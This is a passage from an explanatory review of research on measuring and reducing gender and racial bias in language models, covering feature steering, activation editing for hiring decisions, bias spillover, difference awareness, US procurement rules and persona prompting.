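A direction based on averages can mix several ideas. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's activations, is designed to separate them. It has thousands of features, each with its own direction, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, and can then turn it up or down.

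Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested feature steering on social biases in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model showed less bias but performed worse, according to the summary in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Another early experiment, SHIFT, removed gender-related features from a classifier trained on biased data. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too simple to validate the method. Features that track particular words may be enough for such a task, but text can also reveal gender less directly.

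The best evidence on harder tasks is about race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found a feature in two Gemma 2 models that responded to phrases such as "African American". In hospital notes, it also responded to mentions of cocaine and prison. They then had the models invent patients with particular conditions, and compared switching off the feature with prompting the models to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

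| Condition | No debiasing | Prompt | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The advantage disappeared when the models had to judge real patient notes or decide whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace switched off seven race features in one model and nine in the other, but this changed the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. A prompt telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine abuse, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to say "yes" for white patients. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes, race is spread across many features and entangled with medical concepts.

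Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, also failed to isolate race with sparse features. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.3% of mortgage applications with typically White names and 27.1% of identical applications with typically Black names. Yet the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through nearly all the model's layers. Adding 40 times this difference at certain middle layers reversed almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names. This shows that equal outputs can coexist with a strong internal difference, but such a large intervention doesn't prove that race affects the model's ordinary decisions.

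*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports better results with feature steering than earlier work, but still describes the technique as controlled damage to the model. According to *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026), changing one feature can also disturb unrelated behaviour and push the output in different directions in different contexts.

### Editing race and gender in hiring decisions

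Karvonen and Marks compared prompts with activation edits on a realistic task, deciding which candidates to interview for information technology jobs. They took 111 real résumés and changed the names and pronouns so that each candidate appeared to be Black or White and a woman or a man. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to several paragraphs about fairness. They averaged the results over the four instructions.

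The instructions seemed to work when the models had little other context. The racial gap in interview rates was at most about 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added details such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points appeared, always in favour of Black candidates and women. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps were generally smaller. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became biased.

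Diversity language from the careers pages doesn't seem to explain this, since removing it from Meta's description made little difference. The bias also didn't show in the models' explanations. Claude 4 Sonnet made different decisions on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent group, but never gave race or gender as a reason.

For the four open models, Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations. They calculated race and gender directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, so the edit had to generalize to real résumés. Setting the component along each direction to zero stopped the Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers. They therefore set it to b, the midpoint between the two groups:

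x' = x − (x·v − b)v

In the earlier example, the components are 2 for men and 7 for women, so b = 4.5, and both averages move by 2.5 to (3.5, 3). Setting the component to zero would move the women's average by 7, taking it much further from the values the model normally works with.

The edit applied to every word and every layer. It brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every scenario and usually below 1. It also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, a clue that deleting the candidate's name would not remove. The table shows the loss in general knowledge and the effect on how many candidates the models accepted in the realistic setting.

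| Model | MMLU accuracy | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise for Gemma 3 12B. Raising one group to the level of an equally large group increases the overall rate by half the gap between them. Even if the gaps for race and gender had both been 12 points, closing them this way would have added only about 12 points in total. The edit therefore seems to have also made this model more lenient. MMLU doesn't test whether the edited models still picked the strongest candidates, which an employer would also want to know.

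These results favour editing over prompting for hiring decisions, at least for developers who can access the model's activations. They don't show that either approach improves advice, and the hiring study covers only women and men. A wider problem is that a debiasing prompt may not keep working when the task changes.

### Does a women-versus-men direction cover nonbinary people?

*Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) acknowledges that some notions of gender have several dimensions, but assumes for simplicity that a model may represent gender along one. Mathematically, the difference between women and men need not also capture how nonbinary people differ from both.

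Suppose the average activation for texts about nonbinary people is (7.5, 0). Its component along v is 7.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 4.5, exactly halfway between men and women. Projection has this effect:

| Texts about | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (5, 5) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Men | (2, 1) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Nonbinary people | (7.5, 0) | (4.8, −3.6) |

The representations of women and men now coincide, but that of nonbinary people is still 5 units away, down from about 5.6 units from women before the edit. The model could still treat nonbinary people differently, and a test that compared only women with men would not detect it. The midpoint edit has the same problem because it also changes only the component along v.

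This is an inference from invented positions, not a finding about any model. Three averages usually form a triangle, and making them coincide means removing two directions. Removing one is enough if the nonbinary average lies on the line through the other two. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, LEACE removes at most one direction when it compares only two groups. Karvonen and Marks suggest that future work could edit a whole set of directions for a demographic trait.

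The closest experiment used word embeddings rather than a chatbot's activations. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* calculated the main axis for a list of words such as "he" and "woman", a list of pronouns such as "they" and "xe", and both lists combined. The combined axis had a cosine distance of 1.48 from the first list's axis and 1.93 from the second's. The paper concludes that the combined axis mostly reflects the difference between women and men.

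That conclusion is doubtful. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so the cosines are −0.48 and −0.93. The signs can be ignored, because an axis has no front or back and reversing it changes only the sign. That leaves 0.48 and 0.93, where 1 means the axes are identical, so the combined axis is much closer to the one for "they" and the neopronouns.

On this reading, the women-versus-men axis misses much of the variation among the words, which fits the inference above. This is weak evidence, though, because neopronouns are so rare in the training text that their embeddings are poor. The paper suggests that the combined axis may reflect how common the words are rather than gender. Rarity could also explain why "doctor" had a similarity of 0.809 to "man" and 0.791 to "woman", but only 0.037 to "nonbinary".

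A direct test on a current model would be fairly simple. Researchers could write matched sentences about women, men and nonbinary people, remove the women-versus-men direction from the model's activations, and train a classifier to pick out the sentences about nonbinary people. If the classifier succeeded, they could repeat the hiring experiment with a third version of each résumé to see whether the remaining difference affects decisions.

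## What can go wrong when a model is debiased?

A debiased model can score better on its developers' test without serving people any better, and may even serve them worse. The improvement may not reach other tasks, or debiasing may make the model treat another group worse or weaken its general ability. Debiasing can also lead a model to leave gender out of its writing, or to treat people identically when their situations differ.

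### A better score may not carry over to use

Developers usually measure bias on one task and release the model for many others. Studies of older fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT mostly found that a model's bias before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of its bias afterwards. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested whether the same is true when people adapt a model with a prompt. They used Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B.

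Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two workers and contain "he" or "she". The model has to pick which worker the pronoun refers to. An occupation's bias is how often the model picks it when the pronoun is "he", minus how often it does when the pronoun is "she". If a model picks the carpenter in 80% of sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the bias for carpenters is 50 percentage points. The team measured this for 40 occupations, first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations and then from its answers to a multiple-choice prompt.

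In every model, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94. A second test, with questions about other groups, gave correlations of at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

A correlation reflects the pattern of the biases but not their size. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would still be 1. Something like this happened with the larger Llama model, whose average bias fell from 22.0 points to 9.9 under an ordinary prompt. So the high correlations mean that the same jobs remained stereotyped, not that prompting had no effect.

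The team then tried several debiasing prompts. The table shows results for the smaller Llama model. Accuracy is measured only on sentences where the pronoun can refer to just one of the workers.

| Prompt | Average bias | Correlation with original biases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 27.8 | 0.98 | 94.9% |
| Debiasing instruction | 25.8 | 0.96 | 94.2% |
| Self-debiasing by explanation | 29.0 | 0.97 | 94.0% |
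| Neutral placeholders first, then the original words | 5.7 | 0.69 | 90.3% |
| Reversed stereotypes about "all" workers | 18.1 | −0.62 | 87.9% |
| Reversed stereotypes about "most" workers | 9.3 | −0.47 | 96.0% |

The placeholder method worked well here, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. The reversed stereotypes were statements such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. A negative correlation means that the model now leans toward the opposite stereotypes, which is a different bias and not an absence of bias. With the "all" version, the correlation reached −0.80 in the larger Llama model but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. (Irrelevant statements, such as that all people are alive, left the average bias at about 29 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.)

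Both measurements use the same sentences, so the study tests whether bias persists when the model is asked in a different way, not whether a better benchmark score means less bias in ordinary use. Karvonen and Marks come closer to testing that in their hiring experiment, where anti-bias instructions seemed to work until the prompts included realistic details. Lan and colleagues also warn that low bias in question answering doesn't necessarily mean weak stereotyped associations. Before debiasing, their Qwen3 model was almost perfectly balanced on BBQ's ambiguous questions but preferred the stereotype in about two-thirds of StereoSet's items.

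Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that if a model's original biases carry over to new tasks, correcting them at the source should help in all of those tasks. That is plausible, but a correlation can't establish it, and they make no causal claim. A direct test would debias the underlying model and then repeat the prompted tasks.

### Correcting one bias can worsen another

Models learn about gender, religion and work from the same texts, so their internal representations of these subjects overlap. Changing one can disturb another, an effect researchers call bias spillover. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* tested for this in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The team tried four methods: a debiasing prompt, removing a bias direction from one layer, removing it from the last five layers, and BiasEdit, which changes a small part of the model's parameters. They used each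 method on one type of bias at a time (gender, race, religion or profession), then tested the model on all four types.

The test was StereoSet's combined score. If L is the percentage of items in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to nonsense, and S is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, then

combined score = L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If debiasing lowers S to 55 and L to 75, the score falls to 75 × 45/50 = 67.5, even though the model has become less stereotyped.

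The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 runs. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 comparisons. For example, attempts to correct racial bias lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.2 points. The score combines language ability and stereotyping, so some of these losses reflect damaged language ability rather than stronger stereotypes. The religion results are noisy because they rest on only 78 items.

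Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, instead used direct preference optimization to train three models on BBQ's questions about women and men, then tested them on the benchmark's other subjects. They kept the questions about transgender people out of the training set. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

| Questions | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
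|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men (held out from training) | 73.7% → 94.3% | 78.5% → 93.7% | 94.1% → 98.4% |
| Transgender people | 72.8% → 86.5% | 72.2% → 83.7% | 83.3% → 85.3% |
| Physical appearance, all | 68.7% → 75.1% | 62.8% → 65.7% | 77.5% → 80.7% |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous only | 88.8% → 77.8% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 88.1% → 85.7% |
| Physical appearance, disambiguated only | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 66.9% → 75.6% |

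Overall accuracy rose for every subject, but accuracy on ambiguous questions about appearance fell. Llama's accuracy also fell by 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and by 4.0 on those about disability. This is probably because the models became more likely to name a person, which helps when the context contains the answer but means naming someone without evidence when it doesn't. The study reports accuracy but not BBQ's bias score, so it is unclear whether the new errors followed stereotypes.

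Some methods also damage general ability. Of the methods Lan and colleagues tried on Phi-4-mini, BiasEdit did the most damage, but a developer who looked only at CrowS-Pairs would have chosen it. It reduced stereotyped choices on that benchmark from 59.1% to 53.3%, the best result of any method they tried on the model. But accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions fell from 92.4% to 67.0%, and the StereoSet language score fell from 93.9 to 74.6.

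Spillover can also be helpful. In Paraschou and colleagues' experiment, training on women and men improved the answers about transgender people, and Raj and colleagues found that training on gender examples also reduced other kinds of bias. Debiasing doesn't always make models less capable, either. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports competitive results from a method that preserved the models' understanding of language. Nobody can yet predict whether spillover will help or harm, so developers need to test each group separately and distinguish ambiguous questions from those with a clear answer.

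### Neutrality can remove people from view

A model can avoid gender stereotypes by not mentioning gender, but whether this is fair depends on what it writes when it does mention gender. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) studied this by asking six models to continue a story in which a talking animal says that it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and the prompt gave no clue to its gender. The study ran each combination 50 times at each of two or three levels of randomness, which produced 23,800 stories.

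The table groups main characters by the pronouns used for them. "Ungendered" includes characters called "it" or "they" and those given no pronoun. The last row comes from 1,327 people who completed almost the same story.

| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Ungendered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
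| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| People | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

Only 513 of the stories had a feminine main character, while 9,673 had a masculine one. More than half of the feminine characters were cats. Survey participants wrote only about the river, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories. In those, 2.8% of characters were feminine and 31.6% were masculine. Among characters with a gender, about 8% were feminine in the models' river stories and 25% in the participants' stories.

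The ungendered stories did not meaningfully represent nonbinary people. Singular "they" appeared in only two stories, once for a human side character. The stories usually used "it" instead, a pronoun few people would want a model to use for them.

Finkley and colleagues argue that an emphasis on neutrality can make bias worse by nearly erasing feminine characters. Their figures show a clear skew away from feminine characters, but not that neutrality caused it. OLMo 3 left gender out most often and still had the second-highest share of feminine characters, while GPT-5.1 left it out least often and had one of the lowest. Neutrality may hide a masculine default without creating it. The team is also speculating when it suggests that developers trained the models to be neutral as a safeguard, since "it" is ordinary English for an animal and many of the people in the survey avoided gender too.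 Running the same prompts on OLMo 3 before and after each stage of tuning would show whether tuning made a difference.

Gender-neutral language is often the right choice when a model writes about a real person whose gender it doesn't know, because a guess could misgender them. Fiction is different because the writer decides who the characters are. Finkley and colleagues suggest that models should spread their characters more evenly across genders, including nonbinary ones, and still leave some ungendered. A test of this would have to count characters in all of these categories, because a model that never mentions gender would pass a test that only compares "he" with "she".

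### Equal treatment can be wrong

The right answer sometimes depends on differences between groups. The military draft in the United States, for example, has applied to men but not women, and a model that says otherwise is mistaken. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to recognize such differences "difference awareness". They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded ignoring group differences.

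Their own benchmark has 16,000 multiple-choice questions in eight sets. Four sets are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when US law allows different treatment. In one legal question, a clothing store bans headwear at work. The store may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but the law generally requires it to accommodate a hijab. The other four sets are about values, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Half of the 2,000 questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and the other half call for treating them the same.

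Suppose a model picks the right group in a of the questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly singles out a group in w of the others. Then

difference awareness = a / 1,000

contextual awareness = a / (a + w)

With a = 600 and w = 200, the model scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness. A model that always treats groups the same gets 0 for difference awareness. The two scores have to be read together, because a model that always makes a distinction, and picks the right group whenever there is one, gets a perfect 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness.

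Wang and colleagues tested ten models from 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two existing fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. In three of the larger models, four debiasing prompts lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models correctly said that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed their answer to "neither" when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences led them to make distinctions where they shouldn't.

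The results for facts are the most persuasive. The value questions are scored against official answers that many people would reject. One set is about whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans, white Americans or neither for a given job, and an opponent of affirmative action would often choose "neither". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to pick the sets that fit their purpose and values. The benchmark also leaves out medical differences, such as symptoms that vary by sex, and doesn't give separate scores for gender.

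A model that fails this test may still be able to recognize the differences. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models fall back on equal treatment because it is an easy rule. They propose asking the model first whether group membership should matter to the question, and then for the answer. They tested ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, on the four question sets about values. The two-step method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

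But the first step was unreliable. Llama 3 8B answered that group membership mattered in at least 98.9% of the questions in every set, when the correct share was 50%. GPT-5.6 Luna's share ranged from 10.6% to 96.7% across the sets. In two of the sets, replacing the model's first answer with either the correct or the wrong one made little difference to the final answers, so some of the gain may come from a general push toward distinguishing between groups. The models also had to answer in a single token (a word or fragment of a word), so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do if they could reason before answering.

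In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher (2026) propose a broader goal for open-ended conversations. They call it "bias negotiation", which means deciding when someone's identity is relevant, how to reason about it under uncertainty and how to justify the result. The model should consider which identities might matter, say which ones it is taking into account, ask for missing information and invite correction. In one of their examples, a parent asks about a child's behaviour. Gender affects how children express distress and how readily adults suspect autism or ADHD, so a model that ignores gender may repeat a long-standing pattern of missed diagnoses.

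Asking the user for the relevant fact is better than guessing or giving everyone the same reply, especially when gender doesn't reliably indicate that fact. For example, if a nonbinary person asks about abdominal pain, the model may need to know whether they have a uterus, which their gender doesn't reveal.

Bias negotiation has been proposed but not yet tested. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several public chatbots and found that they could already do parts of it, such as describing group tendencies as probabilities. But the chatbots also avoided hard choices, applied principles inconsistently and spoke about fairness in generic terms. The interviews show how chatbots discuss identity, but not whether bias negotiation would give a parent or patient better help.

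### Is correction itself a bias?

Every debiasing method needs a target that someone has to choose, so some critics see debiasing as a way to build the developer's politics into the model. This objection has shaped the rules for AI that the US federal government buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to give truthful answers and prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

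The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since written a contract clause for AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". The GSA issued the clause around the start of October, before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause contains some of the changes industry groups wanted and has an effective date of 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance supporting the truth-seeking and neutrality directives (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

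Evidence supports the government's concern. Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis, and the debiasing prompts that Wang and colleagues tested turned some correct answers into wrong ones. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, the models favoured Black candidates and women. A public agency has good reason to want accurate answers and to know what value judgments a supplier has built into its model.

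One argument against the rules is that an uncorrected model isn't neutral either, because it reflects the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. Dunivin and colleagues argue that no default is neutral and that some ways of handling identity are better than others. The order also names DEI but no opposing ideology, and it lists "transgenderism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI. A cautious supplier could take that as a reason to remove accurate information about transgender and nonbinary people, which would conflict with the order's requirement that models be truthful.

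The truth-seeking principle is easier to defend because people can check factual answers. Neutrality is harder to define. A model can set out both sides of a disputed policy such as affirmative action, but some choices have no neutral option. A form that offers only "woman" and "man" reflects one view of gender, and adding "nonbinary" reflects another. In such cases, the most useful part of the order may be that it allows judgments users can readily see. If a developer states which groups a model covers and what counts as fair, buyers can decide whether they agree.

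## Can a prompt make a model answer as a given group would?

The simplest way to steer a model is a persona prompt, which tells it to answer as a member of a group. This differs from a demographic cue, which reveals something about the user. Like a debiasing prompt, a persona prompt needs no training data and works on commercial models. Researchers use persona prompts to pilot surveys, predict votes and rate texts. For these uses, the answers must resemble those of real group members, not just change with the group named in the prompt.

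### Ways to write a persona prompt

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulated people with language models. The prompts differed mainly in how they assigned the role and how they identified the group.

| Choice | Form | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Direct | "You are a Hispanic woman" | 30 |
| Role | Third person | "Think of a Hispanic woman" | 14 |
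| Role | Interview | An interviewer asks about gender and race, and the prompt supplies the answers before the real question | 4 |
| Group | Explicit label | "a nonbinary person" | 26 |
| Group | Labelled category | "a person of gender 'nonbinary'" | 12 |
| Group | Name | "Mx. Garcia" | 4 |

"Mx." is a gender-neutral title. Lutz and colleagues signalled gender with titles because guessing it from a first name can misgender people. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) used unisex first names for its nonbinary personas because its source, a set of voter records, lists only women and men.

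There is little agreement on which form of prompt is best. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that writing the prompt in the third person may make a model less likely to take on the persona, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports no consensus on how to find the best wording.

The choice matters because models react strongly to these prompts. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models profiles such as a White liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree, and asked how that person would judge a text. In extreme cases, adding profiles changed about 80% of a model's answers, but accuracy rose by at most 8 percentage points. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, predicted individual people's toxicity ratings correctly 43% of the time without their profiles and 44% with them. No text's label changed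 in every model, which suggests that the changes depended heavily on the model.

### How personas describe themselves

Lutz and colleagues tested five open models with all nine combinations of how a prompt assigns the role and how it indicates the group. The personas covered 15 groups, pairing each of three genders (women, men and nonbinary people) with each of five races or ethnicities (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and White). With two phrasings of each prompt and 100 replies to each, every model wrote 27,000 self-descriptions and as many short social media biographies.

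The researchers assume that race and gender alone shouldn't determine how people describe themselves. One measure is the number of marked words, which appear significantly more often in a group's texts than in those of a comparison group (White people for race, men for gender). If "pronouns" appeared in 40 of 100 self-descriptions by nonbinary personas and one of 100 by male personas, it would be a marked word. Before counting, the researchers removed identity terms that replies had repeated from the prompt. A long list of marked words shows that the model uses a distinctive vocabulary for the group, though not every marked word is a stereotype.

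The other measure, semantic diversity, is how much a group's texts differ in meaning. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, e, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For n texts, the diversity is the average distance d over all pairs:

diversity = [sum of d(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs] / [n(n − 1)/2]

For 100 texts, that is an average over 4,950 distances. A low value means the model keeps writing nearly the same self-description, which is a form of flattening.

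Nonbinary personas generally did worst, with the most marked words and the least diversity, and personas of men did best. "Identity" and "gender" were among the top ten marked words for all five groups of nonbinary personas, but for none of the groups of women or men. The list for White men included "outdoor", "beer" and "honesty".

The result on marked words is less certain than it looks. The main comparison rescales each model's scores so that its best and worst groups are at opposite ends of the scale, which can make small gaps look large. In a regression covering both kinds of text, nonbinary personas had significantly more marked words than men in only one of the five models, OLMo-2-7B (a difference of about 2.6 words). Hispanic personas had significantly more than White personas in four of the five.

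The form of the prompt had a clearer effect. The table shows how many fewer marked words each model used when the prompt gave a name instead of an explicit label, or used an interview format instead of "You are". The last part of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Name | Interview |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | −14.2 | −11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.2 | −6.1 |
| OLMo-2-32B | −5.6 | −3.7 |
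| OLMo-2-7B | −4.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −18.9 | −15.3 |

Names also increased semantic diversity in all five models, and interviews did so in three. Both reduced the share of nonbinary self-descriptions that focused on gender. Names kept models from replying in another language when asked in English to answer as a Hispanic person. OLMo-2-32B did this in 98.8% of its self-descriptions when the prompt used "Think of" and an explicit label, but in none when the prompt gave a last name instead.

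Names may help partly because they steer the model less. Lutz and colleagues chose "Jeanbaptiste" to signal a Black American, but one reply described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris. A model that ignored the persona would produce few marked words, so this measure can't distinguish a fair portrayal from a failure to take on the role.

In interviews, Gemma often refused or answered as an AI assistant. This happened in up to 100% of replies for some combinations, and interviews with nonbinary personas were among the worst affected. The researchers excluded these replies, so Gemma's scores for those combinations are based on few or no texts.

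### Matching survey answers

Surveys are a better test of steering, because real groups do differ in their answers. Lutz and colleagues had the models answer 100 questions from OpinionQA as each persona, then used earth mover's distance to compare the models' answers with the real group's. OpinionQA has no nonbinary or Middle Eastern group, so the comparison covers only eight of the 15 personas and can't show whether an interview prompt brings a model closer to nonbinary people's opinions.

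The best model, OLMo-2-7B, had an average distance of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Interviews significantly improved the match in four of the five models. The evidence for names is weaker, since the finding is only that they did not significantly worsen the match in four models.

Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse on average than random answers. The likely reason is overconfidence, since Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on a single answer in 88% of cases. Suppose 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a group choose each of four ordered answers. A model certain of the first answer has picked the most popular one, but its cumulative probabilities differ from the group's by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These add up to a distance of 1.0, or 0.33 after dividing by the maximum of 3. Spreading the probability evenly gives differences of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.15, for a distance of 0.5, or 0.17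 after dividing.

Llama-3.3-70B could often pick a group's most popular answer but couldn't reproduce the disagreement within the group.

### Does naming the group help?

Lutz and colleagues compared persona prompts with one another and with random answers. A persona prompt is worth using only if it also beats a prompt that names no group. Occhipinti and colleagues made that comparison with their 23 models, which rated how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Their change score is

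Δs = s(group named) − s(no group named)

where s is the similarity between the model's ratings and the group's real ones, based on earth mover's distance. A positive Δs means that naming the group brought the model closer to it.

Four men and four women rated the Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies, which is an example of what this score can miss. The table compares each prediction from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the men's and women's ratings.

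| Group named in the prompt | Match with the men | Match with the women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Men | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Women | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Naming men raised the match with the men by 0.15, and naming women raised the match with the women by 0.03, so both prompts succeed as measured by Δs. Yet the prompt that named men brought the model closer to the women than the prompt that named women did. When the prompt named women, the model put 84% of the probability on "not offensive at all", an answer that only two of the four women gave. One comment with eight raters can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a positive Δs doesn't prove a model has adopted a group's perspective.

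Across all the texts, naming the group improved 10 of the 11 pretrained models, with a mean gain of 0.014. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, five improved, two didn't change and five got worse. Larger models matched people better in general, but persona prompts didn't improve them any more than they improved smaller models.

The tuned models' average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. Naming the group moved the models' answers closer to those of White people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss was for Black raters, at −0.033. Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, using "minority" to mean groups that known model biases disadvantage. Education fits this pattern less well, because people with a high-school education gained and people with graduate degrees lost.

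Naming two attributes didn't solve the problem. The change was +0.009 for White men, −0.019 for Black men and −0.036 for Black women. The loss for Black women was smaller than the sum of the losses for "Black" and "woman", but slightly larger than the loss for "Black" alone.

Most of the harm came from ratings of offensiveness, where the change was −0.074 for Black raters, −0.035 for Asian raters and for women, and −0.087 for Black women. A change of −0.087 on a five-point scale is like moving about a third of the probability one point further from the group's ratings. For politeness ratings, the change was not negative for any minority group.

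### Real differences and imagined ones

An accurate persona prompt would shift a model's ratings by as much as the group's ratings differ from everyone else's. The table compares this shift with the actual difference for ratings of offensiveness, on a scale from 0 ("not offensive at all") to 1 ("very offensive").

| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift in tuned models | Shift in pretrained models |
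|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.005 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.026 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.070 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | −0.044 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.031 |

Black raters found the texts more offensive than average, but the tuned models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet naming women in the prompt made the tuned models rate the texts as noticeably more offensive. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompt brings out a stereotype of the group. The Reddit comment was an exception to the stereotype of women, since the "woman" prompt made the model rate it as less offensive.

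The pretrained models' gains don't show much understanding of the groups either. These models overestimated offensiveness to begin with, and persona prompts mostly lowered their ratings, which brought them closer to everyone's. The models generally underestimated politeness, and persona prompts tended to raise those ratings. This also improved the match, but only 5 of the 11 profiles shifted the ratings in the direction in which the group differed. A stricter test would check whether a model's ratings match a group's better when the prompt names that group than when it names a different one.

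The interview format didn't help the tuned models. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interview, Δs fell by an average of 0.020 and became negative for all 16 groups. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lutz and colleagues, who compared interviews with other persona prompts, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared them with an interview that named no group. An interview could therefore be the best kind of persona prompt and still work less well than an interview that names no group.

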